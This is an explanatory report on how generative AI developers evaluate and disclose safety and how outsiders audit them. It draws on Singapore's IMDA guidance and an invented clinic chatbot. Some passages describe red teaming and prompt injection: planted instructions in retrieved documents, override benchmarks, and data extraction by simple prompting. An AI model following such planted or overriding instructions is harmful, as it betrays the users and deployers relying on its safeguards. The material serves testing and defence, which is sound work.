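# Earning trust in generative AI: how developers evaluate and disclose, and how others check them

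## What developers are asked to show, and why their word is not enough

Generative AI models learn patterns from a large body of training data and produce new text, images or other media with similar characteristics. Older "traditional" models mostly make predictions from historical data, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The best-known generative products are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers ask the public to rely on them for writing, study and work, and sometimes for medical or legal questions. In return, governments and customers have begun to ask the makers for evidence that they looked for the risks, put safeguards in place, tested the result and reported honestly what they found.

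Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and the application developer is the software firm that turned that model into a product. The pharmacy is the deployer because it offers the product to the public, and its customers are the users. A health regulator may have rules about what the chatbot can tell customers, and the pharmacy may hire an outside tester to try it before launch.

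The model in this example is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and usable for many tasks and products. The chatbot is an application built around that model. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is a guide to testing products built on large language models. It lists the usual parts of an application: a filter on what users type, a "system prompt" of standing instructions, often a store of documents in which the application looks up facts, the model itself, and a filter on the reply. Each part can fail. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, from the AI Verify Foundation, a body Singapore set up to develop AI testing tools, also points out that invented answers are far less tolerable in a healthcare application than in a helpdesk for a company's own staff. A good safety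 score for the model is therefore only weak evidence that the pharmacy's chatbot is safe.

### Who knows what

The model developer knows what went into the training data, which tests it ran and which results it left out of the announcement. The software firm knows its own filters and instructions, but most of what it knows about the model comes from the model developer. The pharmacy knows even less, and the customer sees only a text box.

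IMDA accepts that this gap exists throughout the supply chain. Under its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, voluntary guidance from July 2026, deployers need not vouch for upstream details that they cannot verify, such as a model provider's internal safety testing. That is fair to the pharmacy, but its customers, who deal only with the pharmacy, may get no account of the model's testing at all. The information users can find is scattered across terms of service, privacy policies and blog posts, and IMDA considers it either too technical or too much like marketing. The agency cites a reported 2025 case in which a man ended up in hospital after following a chatbot's suggestion to replace table salt with sodium bromide. Nobody can know whether a clearer notice would have stopped him, but he plainly had no good way to judge how much to rely on the answer.

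In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue against simply taking the word of the companies that build the most capable systems, even if no one is lying. People who build a system together tend to share blind spots and keep their doubts to themselves. They are also racing to release it, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. The public rarely learns the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company "softened or withheld" bad findings.

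Buyers who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one have little reason to pay extra for care. A careless developer can make the same claims while spending less on precautions, so competition favours it. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in AI unless someone makes the difference visible to buyers.

They cite the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as evidence that outsiders catch things insiders miss. These two government bodies tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These cases show that outside testing adds something, but not how often developers' published claims are wrong. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and have a professional interest in more such testing.

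Publishing everything would not be enough either. Detailed accounts of safeguards help people get around them, some methods are legitimate trade secrets, and much of the rest needs an expert to interpret it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want someone independent to see the non-public material and report on it.

Whether a system deserves trust is separate from whether people trust it. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites surveys that found high trust in AI, and often over-reliance, in countries including Malaysia, Vietnam and Morocco, and scepticism or disinterest elsewhere. Dias uses "assurance" to mean assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the answer. Good assurance should sometimes lower trust. Usage figures are a weak guide to trust, since IMDA says many people use generative AI despite their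 reservations. The agency's stated goal for its chatbot guidance is "informed engagement, rather than blind faith or excessive scepticism".

### Singapore's 2024 framework

Singapore tried to address these problems together in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, which the AI Verify Foundation wrote with IMDA. The country already had a governance framework for traditional AI, published in 2019 with a second edition in 2020. Generative AI increased some of the old risks, such as bias and misuse, and added others, such as copyright infringement and "hallucination", in which a model confidently states something false. The foundation and IMDA released a draft for international comment on 16 January 2024 and the final version on 30 May.

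The document is guidance and has no legal force. Its stated aim is a "trusted ecosystem" in which people take up AI with confidence and companies keep as much room as possible to innovate. That aim reflects IMDA's two jobs, promoting Singapore's digital economy and regulating it. In light of Dias's point, confidence is an odd target on its own, because it is worth having only if the systems warrant it.

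The framework has nine "dimensions". Accountability is about giving every company in the supply chain a reason to act responsibly toward users, and data covers quality and the disputes over personal and copyrighted material. Five others cover incident reporting, security, content provenance (ways to show where text or an image came from), safety research, and AI for the public good. The remaining two, "Trusted Development and Deployment" and "Testing and Assurance", cover what developers show and who checks it.

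Trusted Development and Deployment proposes baseline safety practices, disclosure and evaluation because outsiders know too little about how developers make their models safe. Even "open-source" releases can leave out the datasets and methods.

The foundation and IMDA leave the choice of baseline practices to model developers and "application deployers", a term they use for both the software firm and the pharmacy. These companies know best what suits their product. Still, the industry was already settling on some common measures. Developers train models further on human feedback to steer them toward safer answers, and they add filters to catch harmful input and output. They also connect models to trusted documents to reduce invented facts. The framework also calls for a risk assessment based on the particular use.

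Disclosure would work like a food label. Developers would publish the same kinds of information in a standard form, including the data they used and the model's intended use and known limits, so that downstream companies and users could compare models and choose sensibly. The level of detail would depend on the need to protect trade secrets and the risk that bad actors could exploit the information. Governments would see more than the public where a model poses potentially high risks, for example to national security.

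The foundation and IMDA are most candid about evaluation. They concede that the two main methods, benchmarking and red teaming (both explained below), "fall far short" of a robust assessment. Most tests measure a model's surface performance, and fewer measure its underlying safety. In 2024 there were too few tools for testing models that handle images and sound as well as text, and too few tests for dangerous capabilities. Testers often had to tailor a test to one model, which made results hard to compare. The foundation and IMDA proposed a baseline set of required safety tests, with stricter ones for sectors such as medical diagnosis. A first list, from October 2023, covered robustness, factuality, bias, toxic output and data governance.

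The three parts depend on one another, which is both a strength and a weakness. Evaluation results go on the label, so the label can be no better than the tests behind it. AI labels are also harder to check than the comparison with food suggests. Anyone with a laboratory can buy a tin of soup and measure its salt, but nobody outside the company can measure a model's training data that way or count the test runs left off the label.

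Testing and Assurance is the framework's response to that difficulty. Independent third parties would test AI systems, as they already do in finance and healthcare. The foundation and IMDA want common testing methods, and eventually formal standards through bodies such as ISO, the international standards organisation. They also suggest building a pool of qualified testers and in time accrediting them. They expected that in the near term outside testers would run the same benchmarks as the developers. That would catch a false score but do much less about a badly chosen test, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria.

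Singapore has since filled in parts of the plan. IMDA's testing guide of January 2026 expands on Testing and Assurance, and its chatbot guidelines apply the label idea to applications. AI agents, which plan and act with some autonomy, have had a separate framework since January 2026, which IMDA updated in May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Disclosure remains voluntary. In September 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the government would make it compulsory for sensitive uses such as healthcare. In its written answer, MDDI (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, did not promise a mandate or rule one out. It called the chatbot guidelines "a voluntary baseline" and said that to address specific risks it would consider how companies deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how well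 existing measures work.

### Telling the kinds of checking apart

The pharmacy's chatbot can help distinguish a few terms that people in this field use loosely. Suppose the main worry is that it will tell a customer to take too much of a painkiller.

An *evaluation* is any structured test of what the chatbot does, can do or refuses to do. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, to include studying the company.) One kind is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. For this chatbot, it might be 200 questions about doses, with correct answers that a pharmacist wrote in advance. IMDA compares a benchmark to an exam with an answer sheet. It is good at covering the mistakes its writers foresaw but poor at finding rare ones. Suppose the chatbot gave a dangerous answer at random, on average once in every 10,000 questions. A 200-question benchmark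 would have about a 2% chance of catching one, but a pharmacy whose chatbot answered 10,000 questions a day would expect one daily.

*Red teaming* is a deliberate search for failures. A tester might pose as a nurse who needs the maximum dose in a hurry, or press the chatbot repeatedly over a long conversation, changing tactics according to the replies. Programs can do this too. The method finds problems that no fixed list contains, but the results depend on the tester's skill and patience, and a red team's failure to find problems does not prove that there are none.

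Suppose the pharmacy advertises that its chatbot answered 98% of dose questions correctly. *Verification* is checking whether that claim is true, for example by obtaining the recorded answers and marking them again. The claim may be true even if the questions were too easy. An *audit* goes further, with an independent examiner using non-public information to compare the company's claims and practices with stated criteria. The auditor might read the failed test runs, ask who approved the launch and on what evidence, and check whether the company followed its own safety policy. Audits vary greatly in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to show how much confidence each one supports.

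*Certification* is a formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a standard. If the software firm holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, a buyer learns something about the firm's procedures but little about how well its chatbot answers questions about painkillers. *Accreditation* is an authorised body's confirmation that a testing or auditing firm is competent. The AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms in October 2026, for one year and only for specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The pharmacy's chatbot may still fail when one of these firms tests it, because the accreditation applies only to the testing firm.

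### The order of the work

The work has five steps, in order: assess, test, disclose, check and update. The pharmacy and its software firm first work out what could go wrong, choose safeguards, and set a pass mark, the result the chatbot must reach before launch. IMDA's testing guide puts this decision before the tests, since a team that sets the mark after seeing the scores will be tempted to pick one the chatbot has already reached.

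Testing comes next, with the safeguards already in place, so that the results describe the product customers will use. The pharmacy can then decide what to tell people. IMDA wants its information card ready by the time the chatbot opens to outside users, even as a pilot, because parents, for example, may want to read it before their children use the chatbot. In principle, outside checking follows, since a checker needs a claim to check, but in practice an outside tester may well do its work before launch. The sequence is much the same for AI agents. IMDA's October 2026 guide for them, as AsiaOne describes it, starts with identifying risks, followed by designing tests, analysing results and logs, and continuous monitoring and retesting. It puts more weight on the steps the agent took than on its final answer alone.

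Updating is easy to neglect after launch, when the documents look finished. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If the software firm switches the pharmacy's chatbot to a different model, the old dose scores no longer apply to the product customers are using, and the pharmacy has to revisit its risk assessment.

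## Assessing risks, choosing safeguards and setting pass marks

A risk assessment has to start from how an application will be used, because an invented answer does far more harm in some applications than in others. The Starter Kit, IMDA's testing guide of January 2026, suggests listing the common situations in which people will use the application, identifying the risks that could arise in each, and deciding which are serious enough to matter. It names five risks to consider: inaccurate or invented answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to "adversarial prompts", which are messages written to defeat the safeguards.

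The guide's worked example is an internal medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises how urgently they need care. It might leave out a condition, invent one, or consistently recommend less care for some groups of patients. IMDA treats leaks and adversarial prompts as lesser concerns because the public cannot access the chatbot.

A public chatbot needs a different ranking. In one invented example, a clinic's website has a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments and medicines. It looks up answers in the clinic's timetable and a set of medicine leaflets, and has no access to patient records. The worst likely failure is that it gives a patient the wrong dose. Adversarial prompts also matter again, because strangers can type anything into it.

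For a finer ranking, a team can rate each risk by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also defines risk as a combination of severity and likelihood. The Starter Kit lists four factors for severity and six for likelihood.

| Factor | What raises the risk | The invented clinic chatbot |
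|---|---|---|
| Severity: domain | Errors can damage health, safety or life chances | Medicines, and sometimes an emergency |
| Severity: people affected | Children, older people, people with disabilities or in distress | Parents ask about children's doses |
| Severity: where it runs | Outsiders can use it | Public website |
| Severity: connected systems | An attack could spread to other systems | Timetable and leaflets only |
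| Likelihood: human oversight | Output takes effect before anyone checks it | Patients read replies first |
| Likelihood: volume | Reviewers cannot keep up | Too many replies to read them all |
| Likelihood: tests of the underlying model | Weak results | The clinic has only the model developer's published scores |
| Likelihood: fine-tuning | Extra training may have eroded the model's safeguards | None by the clinic |
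| Likelihood: open-ended input | Users can type anything | Yes |
| Likelihood: complexity | Ambiguous requests, or several steps of reasoning | "Can I take this with my other tablets?" |

The list has no weights, and simple arithmetic can mislead. Suppose the clinic scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Wrong opening hours, which are trivial but common, score 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a fatal dose, which is catastrophic but rare (5 × 1 = 5). No clinic should treat the two alike, which is one reason to set absolute limits for the worst harms.

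A team can start with a standard list of risks or with the risks that could harm its own users most. IMDA considers the standard list more reassuring when the stakes are high, and the second approach faster. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, took the second approach. It ranked wrong emissions figures first, then attempts to trick the system into reporting "zero-emission" results, then leaks of customers' data.

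NIST's twelve risks include people relying too much on a system or growing emotionally attached to it, a risk that the Starter Kit's shorter list of five leaves out. For example, a patient might get an accurate answer about headache tablets and put off seeing a doctor about the headaches. NIST also concedes that some risks are unknown and that others are hard to estimate, partly because outsiders cannot see the training data.

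IMDA says organisations would generally consider a risk material if it threatens their reputation or legal position, and it lists harm to people's safety and life opportunities as further considerations. The clinic would do better to consider harm to patients first. A patient who takes a wrong dose and recovers at home may never complain, and the clinic's reputation would not suffer.

### What each safeguard leaves uncovered

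The earliest safeguard is data cleaning, in which the model developer removes material it does not want the model to learn, such as illegal images, personal details or information about weapons. NIST points out that training datasets can be too large for people to vet, and cites a report that found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in several commonly used datasets. Increasingly capable models can also produce such images even after training on "clean" data. The clinic has no say over the model's training data, but it can remove old leaflets from its own material.

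Fine-tuning on human feedback adjusts a model after its initial training. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the original model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This makes the original model more likely to refuse a dangerous request, but does not guarantee that it will. Raters can also reward an answer that only sounds right, because some errors are hard to spot. Few people, for example, could recognise a plausible but wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug.

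Later training can undo some of this work. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), cites a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safety. If the clinic fine-tuned its model on friendly letters to patients, it would have to check the model's safety again.

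In retrieval, a search component picks passages from a store of documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. IMDA compares this to an open-book exam, in which a student can open the wrong chapter, or find the right one and misread it. When a parent asks about children's syrup, the clinic's chatbot might fetch the leaflet for adult tablets and quote it accurately. Documents can also be out of date or contain instructions that an attacker planted. Retrieval can also make a model less safe overall, according to work by An and colleagues that Goh and colleagues cite.

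IMDA illustrates the effect of system instructions with a bank's assistant for staff. The assistant gives out a client's home address when it is instructed only to be helpful, but declines when given a longer version that protects contact details. However, the model takes in these instructions as text, and nothing forces it to follow them. Security bodies such as OWASP and MITRE advise against relying on system instructions as critical controls. Goh and colleagues report from two other studies that small changes in wording or length can also weaken safety, so a fix for one failure may cause another.

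IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports that simple prompting techniques could be enough for participants to extract protected data from simulated applications. The applications were built for the contest, so the result is weak evidence of how often real products leak data.

The simplest input and output filters look for listed words, sometimes allowing for altered spellings such as "h8te". Others use a trained classifier, which may score each message for a category such as violence. The developer chooses the score at which the filter blocks a message, and a lower cut-off blocks more harmful messages but also more innocent ones. A crude filter might block "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?", and one that blocked the word "overdose" could stop a parent from getting help when their child had just swallowed a packet of tablets.

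None of these safeguards reliably prevents the clinic's worst case. If the leaflet's dose is one tablet every four hours, "Take two tablets every four hours" is wrong, but it is also polite and legal, so nothing in it would trigger a content filter. Retrieval probably helps most. The clinic could also narrow the chatbot's job so that it shows the leaflet's dosage section word for word and sends any further questions about doses to a pharmacist, though some patients would find that annoying.

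### Making a claim that someone can check

"We filter harmful content" would be true of a chatbot with a list of ten swear words. Before anyone can check such a claim, the company has to say what exactly it is claiming, for which version, under what conditions and on what evidence. The clinic's software firm might write this instead (the figures are invented):

"Version 2.1 of the chatbot declined 291 of 300 requests for help in misusing medicines. It also wrongly declined 6 of 100 ordinary questions about medicines. We tested it on 9 November 2026, in English, with one message per conversation and the filters at their release settings. Two pharmacists marked the replies. We have kept the questions, replies and marks for an auditor."

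The new claim is narrower and less flattering, and someone could show it to be false. "Version 2.1" has to identify a specific combination of model, system instructions, documents and filter settings, since changing any of them can change the replies. NIST suggests that organisations record the version of the underlying model in their inventory of AI systems. A clinic that uses a model over the internet should also ask whether the provider can alter the model without changing its name.

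The conditions let a reader see that the firm did not test long conversations or any language other than English. The language gap can matter. IMDA reports that when a testing firm examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot, the safeguards could pass in English and fail in Chinese. The figure for wrongly declined questions is included because a chatbot that refused everything would score 300 out of 300 on the first test.

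### Setting the pass marks

A pass mark turns the risk assessment into a decision about release. NIST recommends minimum thresholds as part of a "go/no-go" approval, along with a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. In IMDA's view, there is no universal pass mark, because each organisation has to judge what its own application can get wrong.

For some harms the pass mark is zero failures, which IMDA calls a "hard-gate". This applies to benchmarks that contain requests for terrorist material or sexual images of children, or high-stakes topics such as self-harm. The team fixes whatever fails and tests again. A law or sector regulator may also set a pass mark. Passing a hard-gate means only that the developer has dealt with the known cases in the benchmark.

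In other cases, a comparison may be the best available basis for a pass mark. An application that takes over a person's job should do at least as well as the person, which requires testing the person on the same questions. A new version should be at least as safe as the old one. The application should also be at least as safe as its base model, because fine-tuning and new instructions can easily weaken safety. All these comparisons can mislead if the reference is poor, since an update to a bad chatbot can pass by being equally bad.

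A pass mark could also be set by comparison with rival systems. GovTech Singapore's *Responsible AI Bench*, a public ranking, tests models with harmful prompts drawn from Singlish web forums and deliberate attacks. A model that refuses or safely redirects 88% of them ranks in the top third, while one that does so for 84% ranks in the bottom third. A model in the top third may therefore still comply with almost one in eight harmful prompts.

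GovTech Singapore's *Litmus*, a testing service for government applications that the agency labels a proof of concept, offers 1,600 prompts in categories such as security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe, but agencies can adjust this figure. IMDA explains that most users are benign, a few are skilled and persistent, and no application can resist every clever attack.

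That is a sensible reason to tolerate some failures, but it doesn't explain why the pass mark should be 95% rather than 90% or 98%. An application tested on all 1,600 prompts could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. The prompts are designed to provoke bad answers, so ordinary users should meet far fewer. But the overall score doesn't distinguish embarrassing responses from dangerous ones. IMDA therefore wants a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialised advice, to trigger an investigation whatever the overall score.

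The invented clinic follows the same pattern with two pass marks. Its chatbot must answer at least 95% of all test questions correctly, and it must give no wrong dosage answers. Suppose the clinic chose 95% because its reception staff scored that on the same questions. The second mark does not depend on anyone else's score. With only the first mark, the chatbot could go live even if all its mistakes were about doses.

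The clinic also has to decide which answers count as correct and which as wrong. If the leaflet gives the dose and the chatbot declines to answer, the clinic should count that as neither a correct answer nor a wrong dosage answer. A chatbot that declined every dosage question would therefore meet the second mark. It could also meet the first if those questions made up no more than a twentieth of the test and it got everything else right. A pharmacist should decide whether an answer is wrong if it gives the right dose but omits the daily maximum. After tests of a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, IMDA concluded that domain experts must help define safety thresholds.

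Settling these questions before the test guards against choosing a pass mark to fit the score, but IMDA allows changes afterwards. A team might tighten the mark if the failures look worse than it expected, or relax it if another safeguard would catch them. It must have evidence for the change and write it down. This leaves a loophole, since a team under pressure can usually find a reason to relax the mark, but the written record lets an outsider judge that reason.

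### What a sound process adds

Several frameworks assess whether an organisation does this work in an orderly way. The AI Verify testing framework is a checklist of processes for both traditional and generative AI, based on 11 governance principles. It recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms, as well as testing for bias. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around AI: who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks, what controls it applies and how it reviews and improves them. NIST's generative AI volume is voluntary and deals more directly with engineering. For example, it recommends reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning it, adding retrieval or moving it to a new kind of use.

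These frameworks overlap, and Singapore has published tables matching AI Verify's checks to the ISO standard and to NIST's main framework. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, a company can use the toolkit to demonstrate alignment with ISO/IEC 42001 "without onerous cost". That should reduce duplicate paperwork, though a company's own demonstration is weaker evidence than an independent body's certificate.

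A good process makes careful work more likely and leaves records that help people trace a failure, but it cannot make up for a poor test. NIST warns that current testing before release may be inadequate, or may not match the conditions in which people use the system. The clinic could name a responsible manager, assess its risks, fix its pass marks in advance and file every document. Its chatbot could still tell a parent to give a child the adult dose because nobody had included the children's syrup in the test.

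## Testing an application before release

To avoid an omission like the children's syrup, the invented clinic has to write the questions, decide what to count, and choose who or what will mark the replies before anyone runs a test. It also has to read the results carefully, because a few hundred questions prove less than most people expect.

IMDA's Starter Kit recommends testing the whole application first, with every safeguard switched on. Testers type in questions as a patient would and judge only the replies. If the replies aren't good enough, they test the parts separately to find the one at fault, and they read the failures before deciding whether to release. For high-stakes applications, testing the parts is useful even after good results, because a correct reply can hide a fault. The clinic's chatbot might fetch the wrong leaflet and still give the right dose because the model learned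 it in training. If the manufacturer then changed the dose, the chatbot would still give the old one.

The tests differ for each of the kit's five risks.

| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or invented answers | Questions with known answers, and off-topic questions it should decline | Retrieval |
| Bias in decisions | Comparing errors across groups; changing one personal detail | Model, system instructions, input filter |
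| Undesirable content | Harmful, borderline and innocent requests | Filters, system instructions |
| Data leaks | Requests for data the application can reach, and legitimate requests | System instructions, filters |
| Adversarial prompts | Messages or documents that try to override its instructions | Filters, system instructions |

Developers can test for bias in two ways. A parity test compares how often the application is wrong about each group, and in which direction. A hiring tool could be equally accurate about men and women, yet err by accepting weak men and rejecting strong women. No tool can satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once, so the team has to decide which errors matter most. A perturbation test changes a detail that should make no difference, such as the sex on a CV, and checks whether the decision changes. Asenion, a testing firm, did this with a Taiwanese company's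 tool for screening job candidates, submitting identical interview answers from made-up candidates who differed only in sex and race. The clinic's chatbot doesn't make decisions about people, but the clinic could still ask it the same dosage question in fluent and broken English and check that the dose stays the same.

To check for data leaks, testers can plant a "canary", a made-up phrase that appears nowhere else, in the documents the application reads. If the phrase turns up in a reply where it doesn't belong, the application has leaked it. When an application agrees to hand over private data but gives the wrong data, only luck has prevented a leak, and IMDA suggests counting these cases too.

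Adversarial prompts can be direct, when the user's message tries to override the application's instructions, or indirect, when the attack is in a web page or document that the application reads. To test for indirect attacks, testers plant instructions in a document, ask an ordinary question that makes the application fetch it, and check whether the application follows the planted instructions. They measure the share of attacks that succeed, and can also measure how well the application does its normal job during an attack.

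### Writing the questions

IMDA wants test questions to resemble real ones, including those that are misspelled, vague or occasionally malicious. It also wants extra questions wherever a wrong answer could do serious harm, and gives medical dosage as an example. The clinic writes 400 questions with help from a pharmacist and its reception staff. Of these, 300 are about doses and 100 are about other topics, such as appointments and opening hours. With this mix, a chatbot that declined every dosage question could no longer pass, because it would score 25% at most.

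IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Good prompts are hard to find. In a 2025 pilot that paired companies' applications with outside testers, 13 of 17 teams reported trouble finding or generating test data, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Old records often need new labels, and sometimes need names removed, before anyone can use them. Most testers ended up with a few hundred cases.

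Language models can help fill the gap. A model can write a question from each passage of the clinic's leaflets, and the passage then serves as the answer key, provided no other passage answers the question differently. AIDX, a testing firm in the pilot, turned 68 questions about culture, race, religion and general safety into 680 adversarial prompts for a customer-service chatbot. Resaro, another tester, checked summaries written by an anti-money-laundering assistant. A quarter of Resaro's 400 test cases contained deliberate faults, such as missing values and inconsistent numbers, because real data has such faults too.

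Machine-written questions about a medicine tend to borrow the vocabulary of its leaflet, but a worried parent may not know the medicine's name. AIDX tested Synapxe's public health chatbot with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts, and one lesson was that synthetic prompts alone were not enough.

Public benchmarks save developers work, but they may not measure what a developer needs to test. For example, AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, a guide to ready-made tests that accompanied an earlier version of the Starter Kit, lists a 25-prompt test that checks for medical advice given without a disclaimer. An answer that recommends a wrong dose could therefore pass if it adds "please check with your doctor".

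The pilot's test of CheckMate illustrates what custom questions can add. People forward suspicious messages to CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service. An AI agent searches the web, opens pages and scans links, and the user receives a short note with its verdict. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025), the British testing firm Advai started with 450 existing prompts. Of these, 300 came from PINT and 100 from BIPIA, two benchmarks of attempts to override an AI system's instructions, and 50 were Advai's own. Its experts then wrote 386 prompts specifically for CheckMate. A language model produced another 380 modelled on human-written ones, which came to 1,112 queries with repeats.

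A scammer who wants to beat CheckMate needs a message that the agent accepts as genuine but that still deceives the person who receives it. General benchmarks were not written to test for such messages. Advai found the benchmarks a useful first look but a poor indicator of overall robustness, partly because CheckMate's restricted inputs and review steps make it behave differently from a bare model. CheckMate resisted a variety of attacks, and Advai gave much of the credit to those design choices. The AI Verify Foundation's account gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many weaknesses the custom prompts found that the benchmarks had missed. The custom prompts did take more work, as human evaluation took 115 of the 137 hours that Advai recorded.

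### Deciding what to count

A metric is the quantity a test reports, such as the percentage of correct answers. Counting exact matches is enough for multiple-choice questions, but free text is harder to score. Some older metrics count the words a reply shares with a reference answer, which can be badly misleading for doses. If the leaflet reads "Take one tablet every four hours" and the chatbot replies "Take one tablet every two hours", five of the six words match, but the patient would take twice the dose. The reply "A single pill at 4-hour intervals" is correct but shares no words with the leaflet.

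Newer metrics compare meaning, usually using a language model. For longer replies, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and calculating precision and completeness. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that are accurate. Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the reference answer. Suppose the leaflet gives a dose, an interval, a daily maximum and a minimum age. The chatbot gives the dose and the interval correctly but adds a false claim about taking the tablets with food. Its precision is two out of three, and its completeness is two out of four.

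IMDA notes that a question-answering application may reasonably put precision first, because users can ask a follow-up question. That works for questions about opening hours but less well for questions about medicines, because a patient who has never heard of a daily maximum won't ask about it. The AI Verify Foundation gives a similar example from hospital reports, where a colonoscopy summary that omits the number of polyps may be worthless, however well it covers everything else. The clinic should therefore count a dosage answer as wrong if it omits anything the pharmacist has marked as essential.

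When testers have no model answer, they check whether the reply is "grounded" in the source document. This can mean that the source supports every claim, or only that it contradicts none of them. If the leaflet doesn't mention alcohol and the chatbot says the tablets are safe with wine, the reply fails the stricter check but passes the looser one. A summary that copies its source word for word passes both, so IMDA suggests measuring length as well.

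### Choosing a scorer

The scorer applies the metric to each reply. It can be a fixed rule, a language model or a person, and most testers in the pilot combined them.

A fixed rule takes little computing power and gives the same result every time, but it misses anything its author didn't anticipate. It suits replies with a predictable form. CheckMate's verdicts had one, so Advai could pick them out with a simple pattern-matching program.

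A language model can judge tone, paraphrase and completeness across thousands of replies, but it can also give different verdicts on the same reply in different runs, favour longer answers, and share the weaknesses of the model it is marking. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) reports that a language model was viable as a judge in a test of an insurer's road-safety chatbot, but unreliable without additional safeguards. Leigh Bates of PwC warns in the pilot report that a judge from the same model family as the application might be biased, though PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

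People are better at judging cases that are subtle or need expertise, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. At a minute each, the clinic's pharmacist could mark all 300 dosage replies in five hours, which seems worthwhile if it prevents an overdose. A language model could mark the other 100, with the pharmacist or a receptionist checking a sample.

### What 96% means

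In the clinic's test, the chatbot answers 384 of the 400 questions correctly, or 96%, which is above the pass mark of 95%. It might have failed on a different 400 questions of the same kind.

A confidence interval shows how much the score could owe to luck. A common version for percentages, the Wilson interval, includes every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. If the chatbot's true rate were 95%, it would get 380 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 4.4. A score of 384 is less than one standard deviation above 380, so 95% stays in. If the true rate were 93%, the average would be 372 and the standard deviation about 5.1. A score of 384 would then be more than two standard deviations too high, so 93% is out. The usual cut-off for a 95% interval is z = 1.96 standard deviations, and the limits are

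(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed score and n the number of questions. With p = 0.96 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 93.6% to 97.5%.

The true rate could therefore be below the pass mark. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 95% would score 384 or better about one time in five. The clinic's chatbot would have needed 389 correct answers out of 400, or the same 96% score on about 1,825 questions, to put the whole interval at or above 95%. The clinic should decide before testing whether the pass mark applies to the score or to the bottom of the interval. If it applies to the score, the clinic should at least publish the interval too.

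### What no errors means

None of the chatbot's 300 dosage answers was wrong, so it also met the second pass mark. This result doesn't prove that it never makes dosage errors.

Let p now stand for the true rate of wrong dosage answers. The chance that any one answer avoids being wrong is 1 − p, and the chance that n answers in a row do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The clinic wants the highest error rate at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance of happening, so it sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives

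p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 questions, the bound p is 0.99%. It can be approximated as 3/n, which gives 1% here, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. If patients asked 50 dosage questions a day, an error rate of 1% would mean a wrong dose every other day on average, and the clinic's test cannot rule that out.

Smaller tests rule out even less. If an application passes all 100 prompts, the number in most of the harm categories that the AI Verify Foundation lists, its true failure rate could still be 3%. For the 25-prompt medical-advice test, it could be 11%, and for IMDA's minimum of 30 to 50 prompts on a narrow topic, it could be 6% to 10%. That many prompts may be enough to cover the topic, but they are far too few to show that failures are rare.

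Even these bounds assume that the questions are independent and that they represent what patients will ask. If the pharmacist had written ten questions and reworded each 30 times, the clinic would have something closer to ten independent questions than to 300, and the bound for ten is 26%. If the pharmacist chose unusually difficult questions, the error rate in daily use may well be lower. If the questions leave out the children's syrup, the rate may be higher by an amount that no formula can calculate.

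The same reasoning gives the number of questions needed to catch a rare failure. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n questions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the desired confidence C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the clinic would need about 3,000 questions.

IMDA says in a footnote to the Starter Kit that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. The correct figure is ln(0.0001)/ln(0.9999), or about 92,100, which is about nine times as many. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only about 63%.

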